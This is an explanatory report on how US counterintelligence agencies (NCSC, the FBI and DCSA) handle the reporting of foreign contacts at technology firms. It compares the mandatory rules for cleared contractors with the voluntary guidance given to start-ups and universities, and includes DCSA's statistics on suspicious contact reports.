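# US Counterintelligence Outreach to Technology Firms on Reporting Foreign Contacts

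## What contact reporting is and which companies must do it

Contact reporting is a rule or practice by which employees tell their employer, or the government, about certain contacts with foreign persons or suspicious outsiders. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have long asked it of their staff as part of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying. In the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) and the FBI also urge it on technology companies that hold no government secrets, because foreign states want commercial technology too. Whether a company has to comply depends almost entirely on whether it holds a security clearance, which is government approval to handle classified information. Cleared firms must report suspicious approaches as a condition of that approval. Most companies in artificial intelligence, biotechnology,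 quantum computing and similar fields are uncleared, so they receive only advice.

Contact reporting covers three separate acts. First, an employee may tell the employer. A chip designer who receives an odd message, for example, might mention it to the security officer, and the company then decides whether to warn colleagues, drop the matter or take it further. Second, a company may tell the government. Cleared firms send a suspicious contact report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the Defense Department that oversees them. Uncleared firms have no prescribed form and would normally contact an FBI field office. Third, an individual may go directly to the FBI without the employer knowing, which matters at a start-up with no security staff or when the person under suspicion is the boss.

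A company can do one of these without the others. A firm may diligently enforce an internal reporting rule but never pass anything to the government, and an engineer may report to the FBI even if their employer has no rule. A company's statement that it "has contact reporting" is therefore unclear unless it specifies who reports to whom.

### All foreign contacts, or only suspicious ones

Rules also differ in what triggers a report. Under a rule that covers all foreign contacts, employees report any meeting with a foreign national, or a foreign official, whatever they discussed. Employees don't have to judge which meetings matter, so they can't talk themselves out of reporting one. But in a company with foreign customers, investors and co-authors, such a rule would produce a large number of reports about harmless contacts. It can also lead to suspicion of foreign-born colleagues, and federal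 employment law forbids discrimination by national origin. Even the federal rules for people with clearances don't cover every encounter. They focus on close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals and on contact with known or suspected foreign intelligence services.

Under a rule that covers only suspicious contacts, whether an employee must report a contact depends on what the person asked for and whether the request fit the reason given for it. This suits a commercial company better than a rule based on nationality, and it catches the American middleman whom a nationality rule would miss. Its weakness is that it relies on staff to recognise a suspicious approach, which is hard when a competent approach does not look suspicious.

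Counterintelligence officers use the term elicitation for drawing out sensitive information through apparently ordinary conversation or business requests. A paid consulting offer, for example, typically comes by email or through a professional networking site, from someone who claims to be a recruiter or to work for a research firm and offers to pay well for an hour's talk about the industry. The questions start out general and later turn to the employer's products. An invitation to speak at a conference abroad, with expenses paid, puts an engineer among people who have good reason to ask technical questions, and may put the engineer's laptop within reach of a foreign security service.

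An investor may ask to see proprietary data before investing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guidance for start-ups tells founders to consider what they would lose if the investor backed out. Applicants with false identities seek jobs, often remote ones, and the logins that come with them. North Korean IT workers have gotten jobs at American companies this way, mainly to earn wages for the regime, though some have also taken data.

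None of the four requires a professional spy. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) uses the term "non-traditional collector" for someone who acquires technology for a foreign state without a direct relationship with its intelligence service. The newest bulletin on NCSC's publications page, dated April 2026, covers these collectors.

Each of these approaches looks like ordinary business on its own, and usually it is. The argument for reporting is that one engineer cannot tell an eager conference organiser from a front, but a security officer who hears about the same organiser from four engineers has more to judge by, and an FBI analyst who hears about him from four companies has more still.

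### Why a clearance decides the matter

No general US law requires a private company to tell the government that a foreigner has approached its staff. Cleared firms have a duty to report because they sign a security agreement to get classified work. The agreement binds them to federal rules on guarding information, vetting staff and reporting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that they follow these rules, and a firm that does not can lose its clearance and its classified contracts. Employees with personal clearances have their own reporting duties.

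A company can get a clearance only if it needs to see classified material and a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. Having technology that foreign states want is not enough. A machine shop that makes a part for a secret aircraft may therefore have to report foreign contacts, while a start-up with a new battery chemistry and no customers outside the car industry does not have to, even if a foreign government would rather have the battery than the aircraft part.

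The reporting duty can apply to only part of a company, as it does at some AI developers. These developers employ cleared people to do classified government work, and the duty covers that work and those people. Most of what they do falls outside it. A commercial model's training methods and weights (the numerical values that training produces) are unclassified company property. The company's own policy, if it has one, determines whether an uncleared researcher who works on them must report an approach.

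Uncleared firms may still be subject to other licensing and disclosure rules. Export-control law may require a licence before a company shares certain technical knowledge with a foreigner, some foreign investments require a filing with the government committee that reviews them, and contracts and grants can carry disclosure clauses. These duties apply to particular transactions, incidents or sources of funding, and none is a general duty to report approaches to staff.

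### What NCSC, the FBI and DCSA each do

DCSA oversees cleared firms and receives their suspicious contact reports, but it has no comparable authority over firms that never sought classified work.

The FBI investigates whether or not a company holds a security clearance. According to NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division watches foreign spies who work out of embassies, pursues officials who sell secrets, counters foreign governments' plots against dissidents, and investigates academics and private-sector workers who try to take US technology. The bureau also warns companies, sometimes through a defensive briefing for a person or firm it believes is being targeted. Because NCSC does not investigate and DCSA deals with cleared firms, an uncleared company that wants the government to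 act on a report depends mainly on the FBI.

The FBI's capacity to act is in dispute. Christopher Wray, then its director, said in 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese efforts to steal US information or technology and opened a new one roughly every 12 hours. In October 2026 five people familiar with the matter told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many of the 56 field offices had only 50% to 60% of their positions filled, and that several offices had halved the number of squads. They said this was because managers had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson called this false and pointed to counterintelligence task forces of more than 1,500 personnel. That figure includes people from partner agencies and state and local police, so it doesn't show how many of the FBI's own squad positions are vacant. NPR's sources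 are anonymous, and the bureau has published nothing that would let an outsider check their claims.

NCSC coordinates and advises. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code section *Director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center* makes its director the head of national counterintelligence for the whole government, though the position has less power than that title suggests. The President appoints the director, and the Senate confirms the appointment.

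NCSC's legal basis for approaching companies is a single clause, 50 U.S.C. § 3383(e)(7)(B). It lists among NCSC's functions "to carry out and coordinate outreach programs and activities on counterintelligence" to other parts of the government and to the private sector, and to coordinate public warnings about intelligence threats. The clause is part of a 2002 act that created NCSC's predecessor, the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive. Congress updated the name in the act in 2017. Other clauses direct NCSC to consult private-sector entities when preparing its threat assessment and the national counterintelligence strategy.

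The section does not empower NCSC to require private companies to report contacts or do anything else. Paragraph (e)(6) also bars NCSC from carrying out counterintelligence investigations or operations. NCSC can therefore tell a start-up how to recognize a suspect investor, but another agency has to investigate if the start-up meets one.

Congress has since narrowed one of the ways NCSC can work with companies. Until December 2023, the law directed NCSC to "carry out and coordinate surveys" of how vulnerable the government and the private sector were to intelligence threats. The amended law directs it to develop standards and criteria for such surveys. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* lists vulnerability assessments of private entities among the centre's functions, which matches the older wording. The outreach clause did not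 change and is now the main legal basis for NCSC's work with companies.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, is also called the NCSC and also publishes security advice for businesses, but it specialises in computer security and has no role in American counterintelligence. The two are especially easy to confuse on this subject because both are involved in Secure Innovation, the shared guidance for technology start-ups that the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched in 2024. The American centre issues the US edition, and the British one helps produce the UK edition. From here on, NCSC means the American body.

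### NCSC after the cuts of 2025 and 2026

NCSC had problems before the recent upheaval at its parent office. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) found that the centre had no clear mission, limited authority, and too little money and staff, according to AP's *US needs to reform efforts to stop enemy spies, report says* (2022). In December 2023, Congress addressed part of this by adding a mission to the statute, which is to organise and lead strategic planning for the government's counterintelligence, but it did not add any power over companies.

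In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a restructuring that would cut ODNI's workforce by nearly half. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* names three centres whose functions the plan would fold into other parts of the office, and NCSC is not one of them. A month later, however, Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) cited current and former officials who said ODNI was considering reductions to NCSC under a plan to shrink or close it. On 18 September 2025, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Welcomes George W. Street* (2025) announced that the Senate had confirmed a new director for the centre.

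Congress was meanwhile considering more drastic changes. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, in the copy on congress.wiki, had a section transferring the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) to the FBI, which would have put the advice and the investigations in one agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* instead proposed a National Counterintelligence Center with its own functions and authorities. Neither arrangement was in place by September 2026. NCSC's home page that month still placed the center under the Director of National Intelligence, with Street in charge, cited § 3383 as its legal basis, and listed engagement with the private sector among its activities.

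ODNI, which houses NCSC, shrank from about 2,000 employees at the start of President Trump's second term to little more than half that by July 2026, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 200 people had left since the start of June. NCSC's share of the losses is not public, but the centre has continued to publish, including a toolkit for protecting scientific research dated March 2026 and the April 2026 bulletin.

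If anything, the bills for fiscal 2027 point towards keeping NCSC. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would strengthen the centre's relationship with state, local, tribal and territorial governments and its role in sharing threat information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would abolish several ODNI units and move the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department's own university. The bill's title on ODNI would not transfer NCSC. One provision in that title would put into law that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, so NCSC would still have to rely on persuasion with uncleared firms.

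## What cleared contractors must report and what their reports yield

Cleared firms' reporting duties come from two federal rules. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations binds the company, and Security Executive Agent Directive 3 binds each person with access to classified information. The Director of National Intelligence issues such directives as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance rules across the government. Part 117 also requires contractors and their cleared employees to follow the directive.

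### What the company must report

Contractors must report the most serious matters to the FBI. Under section 117.8 of the regulation (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*), a contractor that learns of possible or proven espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at any of its locations must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office. It may phone first but must follow up in writing, whatever the FBI decides to do. It must also send a copy of the report to the agency that oversees its classified work, which for Defense Department contractors is DCSA.

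Cleared contractors must report suspicious contacts to DCSA. These include attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to get classified information without authorisation, to gain illegal access to the cleared facility, or to elicit information from an employee who is eligible for classified access. They also include any contact which suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting such an employee. The elicitation clause refers to "information" rather than "classified information", so a stranger's probing questions about an unclassified product can require a report if the employee holds a clearance.

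The regulation sets no deadline in days for reporting a suspicious contact, but a cleared defence contractor must report a cyber incident on a classified system immediately. If classified information may have leaked, the company must begin an inquiry at once and, if the inquiry confirms the loss, promptly send DCSA an initial report.

Cleared contractors must report many things besides foreign contacts, including adverse information about cleared employees, though not rumour or innuendo, and an employee's refusal to sign the standard secrecy agreement. A contractor that enters talks that could reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control must give DCSA the details in writing. An uncleared start-up in similar talks has no comparable duty to tell a security agency at that stage.

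### What the employee must report

A cleared employee normally reports to the company's facility security officer, who manages its security programme and its dealings with DCSA. The directive by the Security Executive Agent (2017) concentrates on employees' private lives and leaves contacts made in the course of official duties to each agency's own rules. Employees must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information. They don't have to report limited or casual public contact, such as a chat with a foreign tourist on a train. A friendship that began in an online game may need a report, because reporting depends on the nature of the relationship and not how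 it started.

DCSA applies the directive to its contractors through its own guidance. Its *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* lists both official and private foreign contacts as reportable for people with Secret or Top Secret access.

People at both levels must also report attempts to elicit, buy or extort classified information, or other information that the law specifically protects from disclosure. This duty is narrower than the company's. If someone questions a cleared employee about an ordinary trade secret, the employee may have nothing to report under this item of the directive, but the regulation still requires the company to report the approach if it hears of it. To cover both rules, companies tell cleared staff to report every suspicious approach and let the security officer decide which rule applies.

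Under the directive, people with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, direct involvement in foreign business, voting in a foreign election, marriage, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more. Cleared people must also report certain behaviour in other cleared people, including unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse and unwillingness to follow security rules.

Employees must report planned activities beforehand or, failing that, as soon as possible after they begin. Private foreign travel normally needs advance approval, and travellers who deviate from their itinerary must report the change within five business days of returning.

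A report of attempted elicitation should give the date, the names of those involved, the method of contact, any electronic address and the type of information sought. Analysts can use these details to connect reports. Two firms may describe the same "market researcher" differently, but if he used the same email address with both, an analyst can match the reports.

Someone who fails to report can lose eligibility for classified access and any job that depends on it, and the company can lose its classified work. These are the main penalties, and neither section 117.8 nor the directive sets a fine for failing to report. The company must also keep a graduated scale of discipline for employees who violate security rules or handle classified material negligently, and it must tell DCSA what action it took against anyone responsible for a violation.

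### What the reports yielded in fiscal 2025

DCSA summarises the reports it receives in an annual publication, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. According to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026), the 2026 edition draws on more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports that cleared facilities submitted in the fiscal year ending September 2025. DCSA used these reports to identify roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology.

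DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). That works out to fewer than two reports per facility a year, and one identified incident for every four or five facilities. These rates probably vary widely, since a big aircraft manufacturer has far more staff for outsiders to approach than a machine shop.

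The most common method was what DCSA calls exploitation of experts, at 28% of incidents. Foreign entities typically tried to reach a cleared specialist by offering a consultation, asking for a peer review or sending a conference invitation. The share was 21% in DCSA's release on the previous year's data. Résumé submissions had been the leading method that year, according to a legal commentary on the new report (Mondaq, 2026). DCSA separately records how each approach arrived. Email accounted for 30%, academic résumés for 15% and web forms for 14%.

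East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of the reporting and the Near East for 19%. According to Mondaq, East Asia and the Pacific's share has risen over the past three years while the Near East's has fallen. These shares depend on what cleared staff noticed and reported, so they also reflect what staff were trained to look for. They also do not show which government, if any, was involved. Commercial entities were the most frequent type of collector in several regions, and some foreign entities used intermediaries or front companies to get around sanctions and export controls.

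The three most targeted categories were services and other products, electronics, and aeronautic systems, which together made up 41% of reporting. Foreign entities also pursued AI-enabled software, drones and restricted satellite imagery.

### Why the yearly totals are hard to compare

DCSA has used the term "suspicious contact report" for two different things. The 6,026 reports in the edition of its *Targeting U.S. Technologies* that covers fiscal 2018 are only those that DCSA judged to have at least an even chance of describing a real attempt to get protected information or compromise a cleared employee. The 22,000 for fiscal 2025 are all the reports that firms sent in, before DCSA sorted them. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show how much reporting grew.

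The 6,026 figure is better compared with the 2,900 incidents, which would suggest that identified attempts fell by about half. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the 2018 definition covered attempts by a person of any nationality, while the 2025 count covers incidents involving foreign entities. Part of the fall may come from the narrower definition.

DCSA received nearly 24,000 reports in fiscal 2021 and identified "thousands" of incidents of concern, according to HSToday. In August 2025 David Cattler, then DCSA's director, said the agency had received more than 32,000 reports "last year" and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. He most likely meant fiscal 2024.

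| Fiscal year | Reports from firms | Incidents or reports DCSA singled out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 6,026 | DCSA |
| 2021 | nearly 24,000 | "thousands" | HSToday |
| 2024 | more than 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | ALXnow |
| 2025 | more than 22,000 | about 2,900 | ExecutiveGov |

Officials' spoken figures also vary. Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries* quotes a DCSA official named Redding, who spoke of 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity". He may have been rounding, or counting something broader than Cattler was.

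Reports fell from 32,000 to 22,000 in a single year, and neither ExecutiveGov nor Mondaq gives a reason. Firms may have screened out more weak reports before sending them, DCSA may have changed what it counts, or staff may have reported less. Incidents fell by only between 100 and 1,100, if Cattler's "serious" reports are comparable with the published incidents. If DCSA applied the same standard in both years, it would have set aside most of the missing 10,000 reports anyway.

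### What one in eight shows

The 2,900 identified incidents amount to about one for every eight reports (13% of 22,000). Cattler's figures for the year before give between one in eight and one in eleven, and Redding's give between one in six and one in eight. The counts differ, but in all of them DCSA sets aside most of the reports it receives.

The one-in-eight figure is correct only if each incident came from a single report. If DCSA combined several firms' accounts of the same approach into one incident, more than one report in eight contributed to a finding.

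The ratio suggests how many harmless reports a company should expect if it sets its own reporting rule. A security officer who finds one report in eight worth pursuing is doing about as well as the mandatory system. The process therefore has to be quick, and staff shouldn't feel foolish when a report comes to nothing.

It is much weaker evidence of what reporting is worth, because a report that DCSA sets aside may become useful months later if a second firm reports the same conference organiser and he has by then asked for test data. This is plausible, but DCSA does not publish how often it happens.

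The ratio also leaves out unreported approaches. If staff reported half of all real attempts, the true number in fiscal 2025 was about 5,800, and if they reported a tenth, it was about 29,000, but the ratio would be one in eight either way. A company could improve its ratio by telling staff to report only when they are sure, but it would then lose the borderline cases, which a competent intelligence officer tries to create.

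These totals also don't show how many incidents led the FBI to open a case or how many thefts the reports prevented. Measuring prevention would require knowing what the company would have lost if the employee had not reported the approach, which is rarely possible. The counts do show that a large workforce will report regularly when required to, and that trained reviewers take a few thousand of the reported cases seriously each year.

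### Why cleared firms keep reporting

Every cleared firm has someone whose job includes receiving reports. Under eCFR's *Procedures*, contractors must appoint security officials to oversee the rules inside the company, and these officials must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances. Employees learn their duties when they first receive access and again in annual refresher training. DCSA also runs its own campaigns, and in January 2026 it told security officers to update their training to cover approaches through experts and business partners and urged staff to file suspicious contact reports.

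DCSA then checks contractors through security reviews. It carried out more than 4,600 in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 security violations, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That is roughly one review for every three of the 13,000 facilities. Between reviews, a company must formally inspect itself at least once a year, and a senior manager must then certify to the government in writing that the inspection took place, according to the requirement quoted in *NISPOM in 2026* (2026), a guide on a job board for cleared workers.

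The Security Executive Agent's directive dates from June 2017, but DCSA began checking contractors' compliance with it only on 1 March 2022 (DCSA, 2022). GAO's audit recommended better risk management in DCSA's oversight of industry. The audit's count of violations covers security failures in general, so it does not show how often cleared firms fail to report approaches they hear of.

The regulation also gives companies some legal protection. It cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 federal appeals decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that the government requires. Because the protection depends on that requirement, an uncleared firm that volunteers its suspicions about an employee would have to rely on other law, and its lawyers may advise it to say less.

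An uncleared firm can copy much of this. It can name a security officer, train staff every year, write a reporting rule and discipline people who ignore it, although a 15-person start-up will probably give the security job to someone who already has another one. But it has no outside inspector and no clearance to lose. If its managers stop enforcing the rule during a busy product launch, no government official will notice and no contract will be at risk. This lack of outside enforcement is probably the largest difference between cleared and uncleared firms, because reporting takes time now and any benefit comes later, often to another company.

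Some parts of the mandatory system also suit ordinary employers poorly. Cleared people accept questions about debts, alcohol treatment and foreign partners as a condition of access to secrets, but a private company that put the same questions to its whole staff would invite privacy complaints. The regulation's wording on suspicious contacts is easier to borrow because it does not require information about employees' private lives.

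### Who is covered at an AI developer

Outsiders can't easily tell which AI developers hold facility clearances. DCSA does not publish a list of cleared firms, and federal rules forbid contractors from using their clearances in advertising, though a job notice may say that the position requires a clearance. The clearest cases are large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which develop AI models and also run classified computing services for the government. Those services require cleared facilities and staff.

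An AI company can win a defence contract without holding a facility clearance, because the work may be unclassified or a cleared partner may do the classified part. Anthropic, for instance, first offered its models for secret-level work in 2024 through an environment that Palantir, an established defence contractor, operated on Amazon's cloud. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but these awards alone don't show that the companies are cleared. A job advert that asks for a security clearance is better evidence, though the employee may work under another company's facility clearance.

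Suppose a consulting firm emails two researchers at a developer that holds a facility clearance, offering to pay each for an hour's talk about training methods. The first has a clearance and adapts a model for an intelligence agency, while the second has no clearance and works on the next commercial model. If the offer looks suspicious, the company must report that the first researcher was approached. It generally has no duty to report that the second was approached unless the sender was trying to reach classified information or the cleared facility, even though the second researcher may know far more about what the sender wants.

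Because a clearance applies to a person rather than a project, a cleared researcher who spends most of the week on the commercial model must still report foreign contacts under the directive, both at work and at home. That duty ends when the researcher's access ends, even if the commercial work becomes more valuable.

The FBI clause is broader. It applies to possible espionage at any of the contractor's locations and does not mention cleared staff or classified material. Read literally, it would require a cleared AI developer to tell the FBI if it suspected a foreign service of trying to steal the weights of a commercial model from an office where nobody holds a clearance. However, the section does not define espionage, and a company could argue that the word means the theft of government secrets. If a developer places its classified work in a separate subsidiary, the regulation may bind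 only that subsidiary.

Other reporting duties also depend on whether classified work is involved. A contractor must immediately report an intrusion into a classified system, but its contracts determine whether it must report one into an unclassified system, such as the computers that train a commercial model. Foreign investment is the main exception, because a change in who controls the contractor affects the whole company, including the parts that never touch classified work.

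This also limits what DCSA's figures can show about AI. The 2026 report names AI-enabled software among the technologies that foreign entities pursued, but the evidence comes from cleared firms. An approach to an uncleared researcher normally does not appear in the 22,000 reports, even if the researcher told someone.

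## What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises technology companies

Uncleared firms depend on advice because no regulation covers what they should do when a stranger offers an engineer money for an hour's talk. NCSC advises technology companies to make it easy for staff to report security concerns, but its main guidance for them does not recommend a contact-reporting rule, describe the approaches staff should report, or suggest calling the FBI. NCSC gives universities fuller instructions, including a list of warning signs and the FBI's telephone number.

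### From a list of technologies to advice for start-ups

In October 2021, NCSC published a fact sheet on the technologies it most wanted American industry to protect from China and Russia. It chose artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, the bioeconomy, quantum information science and semiconductors because the stakes for the United States were potentially greatest there, according to Defense Daily's *ODNI Outlines Counter-Intel Priority Technology Areas For Industry*. The fact sheet responded to both legal and illegal efforts to acquire technology. An employee who receives a lawful job offer or joint venture proposal has no crime to report, so a company that wants to know about such offers has to ask employees to report them.

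That year NCSC also issued a guide to insider threats for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications. Defense Daily's *Foreign Actors Trying To Compromise U.S. Workers, ODNI Warns* reported NCSC's reasoning that foreign actors were trying to exploit vulnerable workers, and that this threat was growing although it drew less attention than remote hacking. NCSC's list of publications, *Resources*, dates the guide September 2024, which is probably when NCSC posted the file, since several other insider-threat documents on the list have the same date. The US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure, so a large software company could take the guide as addressed to it, but a start-up with a new battery chemistry probably would not.

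Since 2023 NCSC has also issued a series of bulletins, each describing one foreign intelligence threat, its effects and ways to reduce it. NCSC's *Safeguarding Our Future* lists 14 issued between March 2023 and April 2026. Some cover subjects with little connection to start-ups, such as sabotage and the weaknesses of commercial electronic locks. The three most relevant to technology companies are *Safeguarding Our Innovation* (July 2024), *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups* (September 2025) and the bulletin on non-traditional collectors (April 2026).

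A company can read the bulletins on NCSC's website or write to join its mailing list only if someone there knows that NCSC exists. A defence contractor's security officer very likely does, but a biotechnology founder with ten employees may never have heard of it and, unlike the contractor, has no other source of instructions.

### What Secure Innovation asks of a company

NCSC's fullest advice to technology companies is the American edition of *Secure Innovation*, the Five Eyes guidance for start-ups. It grew out of an October 2023 meeting where the heads of the five countries' domestic security and intelligence agencies announced shared principles for protecting technology companies. A year later, NCSC's *Secure Innovation* set out advice for companies and their investors. NCSC describes the measures as cost-effective steps companies can take "from day one".

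NCSC advises start-ups to first work out which assets their success depends on and how much risk they will accept, then limit access to those assets to people who need it. MeriTalk quotes NCSC's admission that a small company cannot protect everything against every threat. MeriTalk also reports that NCSC urges start-ups to make one board member responsible for security. That person would be an obvious choice to receive reports from staff, although at a very small firm it may be the founder, whom investors also approach.

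NCSC discusses reporting late in its guidance, in the advice on growing teams. It warns that a small company can rely on its people knowing and trusting one another, but that this stops working as the company hires. It therefore advises founders to build a culture in which staff can speak openly, and adds, "It should be easy and routine for employees to report concerns." It says managers should handle concerns sensitively, avoid blame, and tell those involved what happened. NCSC also asks companies to "consider" security training for all staff, from the time of hiring, so that they know the threats, their duties and how to report.

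The advice to tell people what came of their report is useful because most reports lead nowhere, even in the mandatory system, and an engineer who mentions an odd email and hears nothing back has little reason to mention the next one.

"Concerns" is a broad term that could include an unlocked laboratory, a colleague who copies files at midnight or an investor who asks too many questions. NCSC does not ask staff to report contacts as such, and it does not distinguish foreign contacts from others. It says the company should make reporting easy. It also tells founders that they must be able to trust their workforce to report potential security incidents, but it does not tell them to make reporting compulsory.

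The company advice lists seven ways in which a hostile actor can reach a company's assets:

- insiders
- cyber attacks
- physical access
- international travel
- investment
- foreign laws that apply when a company expands abroad
- suppliers

The list does not include elicitation, so a paid consulting offer or a flattering request for a peer review has no obvious place in it, though attempts to exploit experts in this way were the most common method in DCSA's figures for cleared firms. The set also includes separate documents with scenarios, travel guidance and due-diligence guidance, so a founder who reads only the main text misses some of NCSC's advice.

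In the main text, NCSC advises companies to consider whether a planned trip brings extra risk and to take appropriate steps. NCSC does not suggest that companies approve trips in advance, which the rules for cleared people normally require, or ask returning travellers whom they met.

NCSC's advice on warning signs in employees also differs from the rules for cleared people. Its list includes debt, unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse and mishandling of sensitive data, some of which cleared people must report in each other. NCSC instead advises start-ups to watch for these signs and help the employee with whatever has gone wrong. This is kinder and probably more practical for a private employer, which has no security clearance to withdraw.

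The main text gives the least guidance on whom to contact outside the company. NCSC advises founders to write an incident plan with contact details for people who can help them identify an incident, such as a web-hosting provider, IT support and an insurance company. It also says that a good record of an incident helps a company decide where it needs to report. But the main text names no FBI office or other agency to contact about a suspicious approach, so founders would have to work out for themselves whom to tell about a suspicious investor.

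NCSC describes all of this as general guidance, tells companies to consult independent experts and accepts no liability for the results.

### What investors could add

NCSC suggests that investors, who have power over a company that NCSC lacks, consider writing security requirements into their funding agreements. An investor could make contact reporting a condition of funding, ask about it at board meetings, and withhold the next round if the company had stopped doing it. That would give an uncleared firm an outside check like the one DCSA provides for cleared firms.

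NCSC gives investors a list of questions for the companies they fund, such as whether the board is responsible for security, whether the company has tested an incident plan, and whether it detects and investigates unexpected behaviour in its IT and staff. None of the questions is about whether employees know how to report an approach, so an investor could go through the whole list without finding out that a company had no reporting channel.

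Some of the approaches that worry NCSC come from investors, and a fund that wants a start-up's data for a foreign government has no reason to insist that the start-up's staff report odd requests. The suggestion works only if at least one honest investor has enough influence to press for it.

### Where the wording came from

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center drew its sentence on reporting from earlier British guidance. *Secure Innovation* (2023), by Britain's National Protective Security Authority and National Cyber Security Centre, had already advised start-ups to make it "easy and routine to report any concerns". The British text also contains the advice on blame and on keeping people informed, in nearly the same words.

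This may explain why the American edition doesn't refer readers to the FBI, since text shared by five countries cannot name one country's police. But NCSC did adapt other passages for American readers, adding details such as US export controls and a note on the Chinese law that can compel people to help state intelligence work. It could also have added a line about the FBI.

The British booklet includes a case in which reporting worked. In August 2020, criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malware at one of the company's factories so they could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested a Russian national. The case shows that one report can stop a serious attack, but a cash offer to plant malware is plainly criminal, whereas the consulting offers that NCSC and DCSA worry about look like ordinary work. The case also doesn't show that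 a reporting rule made the difference, because an honest employee might have reported the offer without one.

Another case in the booklet concerns an employee of a US agrochemical and biotechnology company who allegedly stayed in contact with Chinese officials about possible jobs for two years. He travelled to China for interviews and implied that he could reproduce his employer's technology. After he resigned, he allegedly copied it to a memory card, and officials stopped him before he could board a one-way flight. A contact-reporting rule would cover those two years of contact, but an employee who intends to take technology with him will not obey it. NPSA and the British NCSC conclude that the company could have caught him by monitoring travel, IT use and access to buildings. Contact reporting is much more effective when outsiders approach loyal staff, who are willing to tell their employer.

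### What NCSC tells universities

In August 2025, NCSC published *Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin of more than 30 pages for universities, researchers and students. ODNI issued it at the start of the school year to warn of increasing foreign threats to research, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Issue New Guidance to Help U.S. Colleges and Universities* (2025). Its page on reporting gives much more specific instructions than those for start-ups.

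NCSC first explains how to recognize a suspicious approach. Signs of elicitation include a professional contact who asks for information outside the scope of a contract, a request to move a conversation off official networks, and an acquaintance who knows or cares unusually much about one's work. Other signs are unsolicited requests for papers, peer reviews or conference talks, and offers of consulting jobs from real or fictitious companies.

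The bulletin includes cases that illustrate the warning signs. In one, a South Korean consulting firm advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unnamed clients at upwards of $300 an hour, and turned out to be a front for China's People's Liberation Army. NCSC also describes expert networks, firms that connect specialists with clients who pay to question them. In fiscal 2023 some of these networks contacted employees of cleared contractors by email, telephone and social media, and offered paid consultations on subjects such as hypersonic missiles and fighter aircraft. Some sent a list of questions. The networks were based in China, Russia, Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, so a network with a local address may still have a foreign client.

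The bulletin then tells readers that they can report to campus police, the research security office or another suitable member of staff. They can also report suspicious activity, or "outreach by foreign-linked actors", to the local FBI field office or through the FBI's tip website or telephone line. Computer crime goes to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Universities that hold clearances have the same legal duty to report as other cleared contractors, and NCSC tells them to contact their local DCSA counterintelligence agent. In a separate table of precautions, NCSC tells institutions to "establish reporting procedures" and to teach staff and students what to look for.

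The table below compares the reporting advice in several NCSC publications with that in the British booklet. It does not cover everything NCSC has written on the subject.

| Publication and date | Audience | Who reports, and what | Where reports go | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secure Innovation*, British booklet (2023) | UK start-ups | Staff; any concern | Inside the company | Recommended as part of a good security culture |
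| *Safeguarding Our Innovation* (July 2024) | US start-ups that seek investment | No reporting advice in ITPro's account | – | – |
| *Secure Innovation*, main company advice (October 2024) | US emerging-technology companies | Employees; any security concern | Inside the company; no agency named | Reporting "should" be easy; "consider" training |
| *Secure Innovation*, main investor advice (October 2024) | Investors in those companies | No advice on reports by staff | – | – |
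| Sabotage bulletin (November 2024) | US defence industry and other private companies | Employees; suspicious activity | Not in Delfi's account | Companies advised to stress reporting in training |
| *Safeguarding Academia* (August 2025) | Universities, researchers and students | Anyone on campus; suspicious activity and foreign-linked outreach | Campus offices, the FBI, and DCSA for cleared institutions | Direct instruction to report; legal duty only for cleared institutions |

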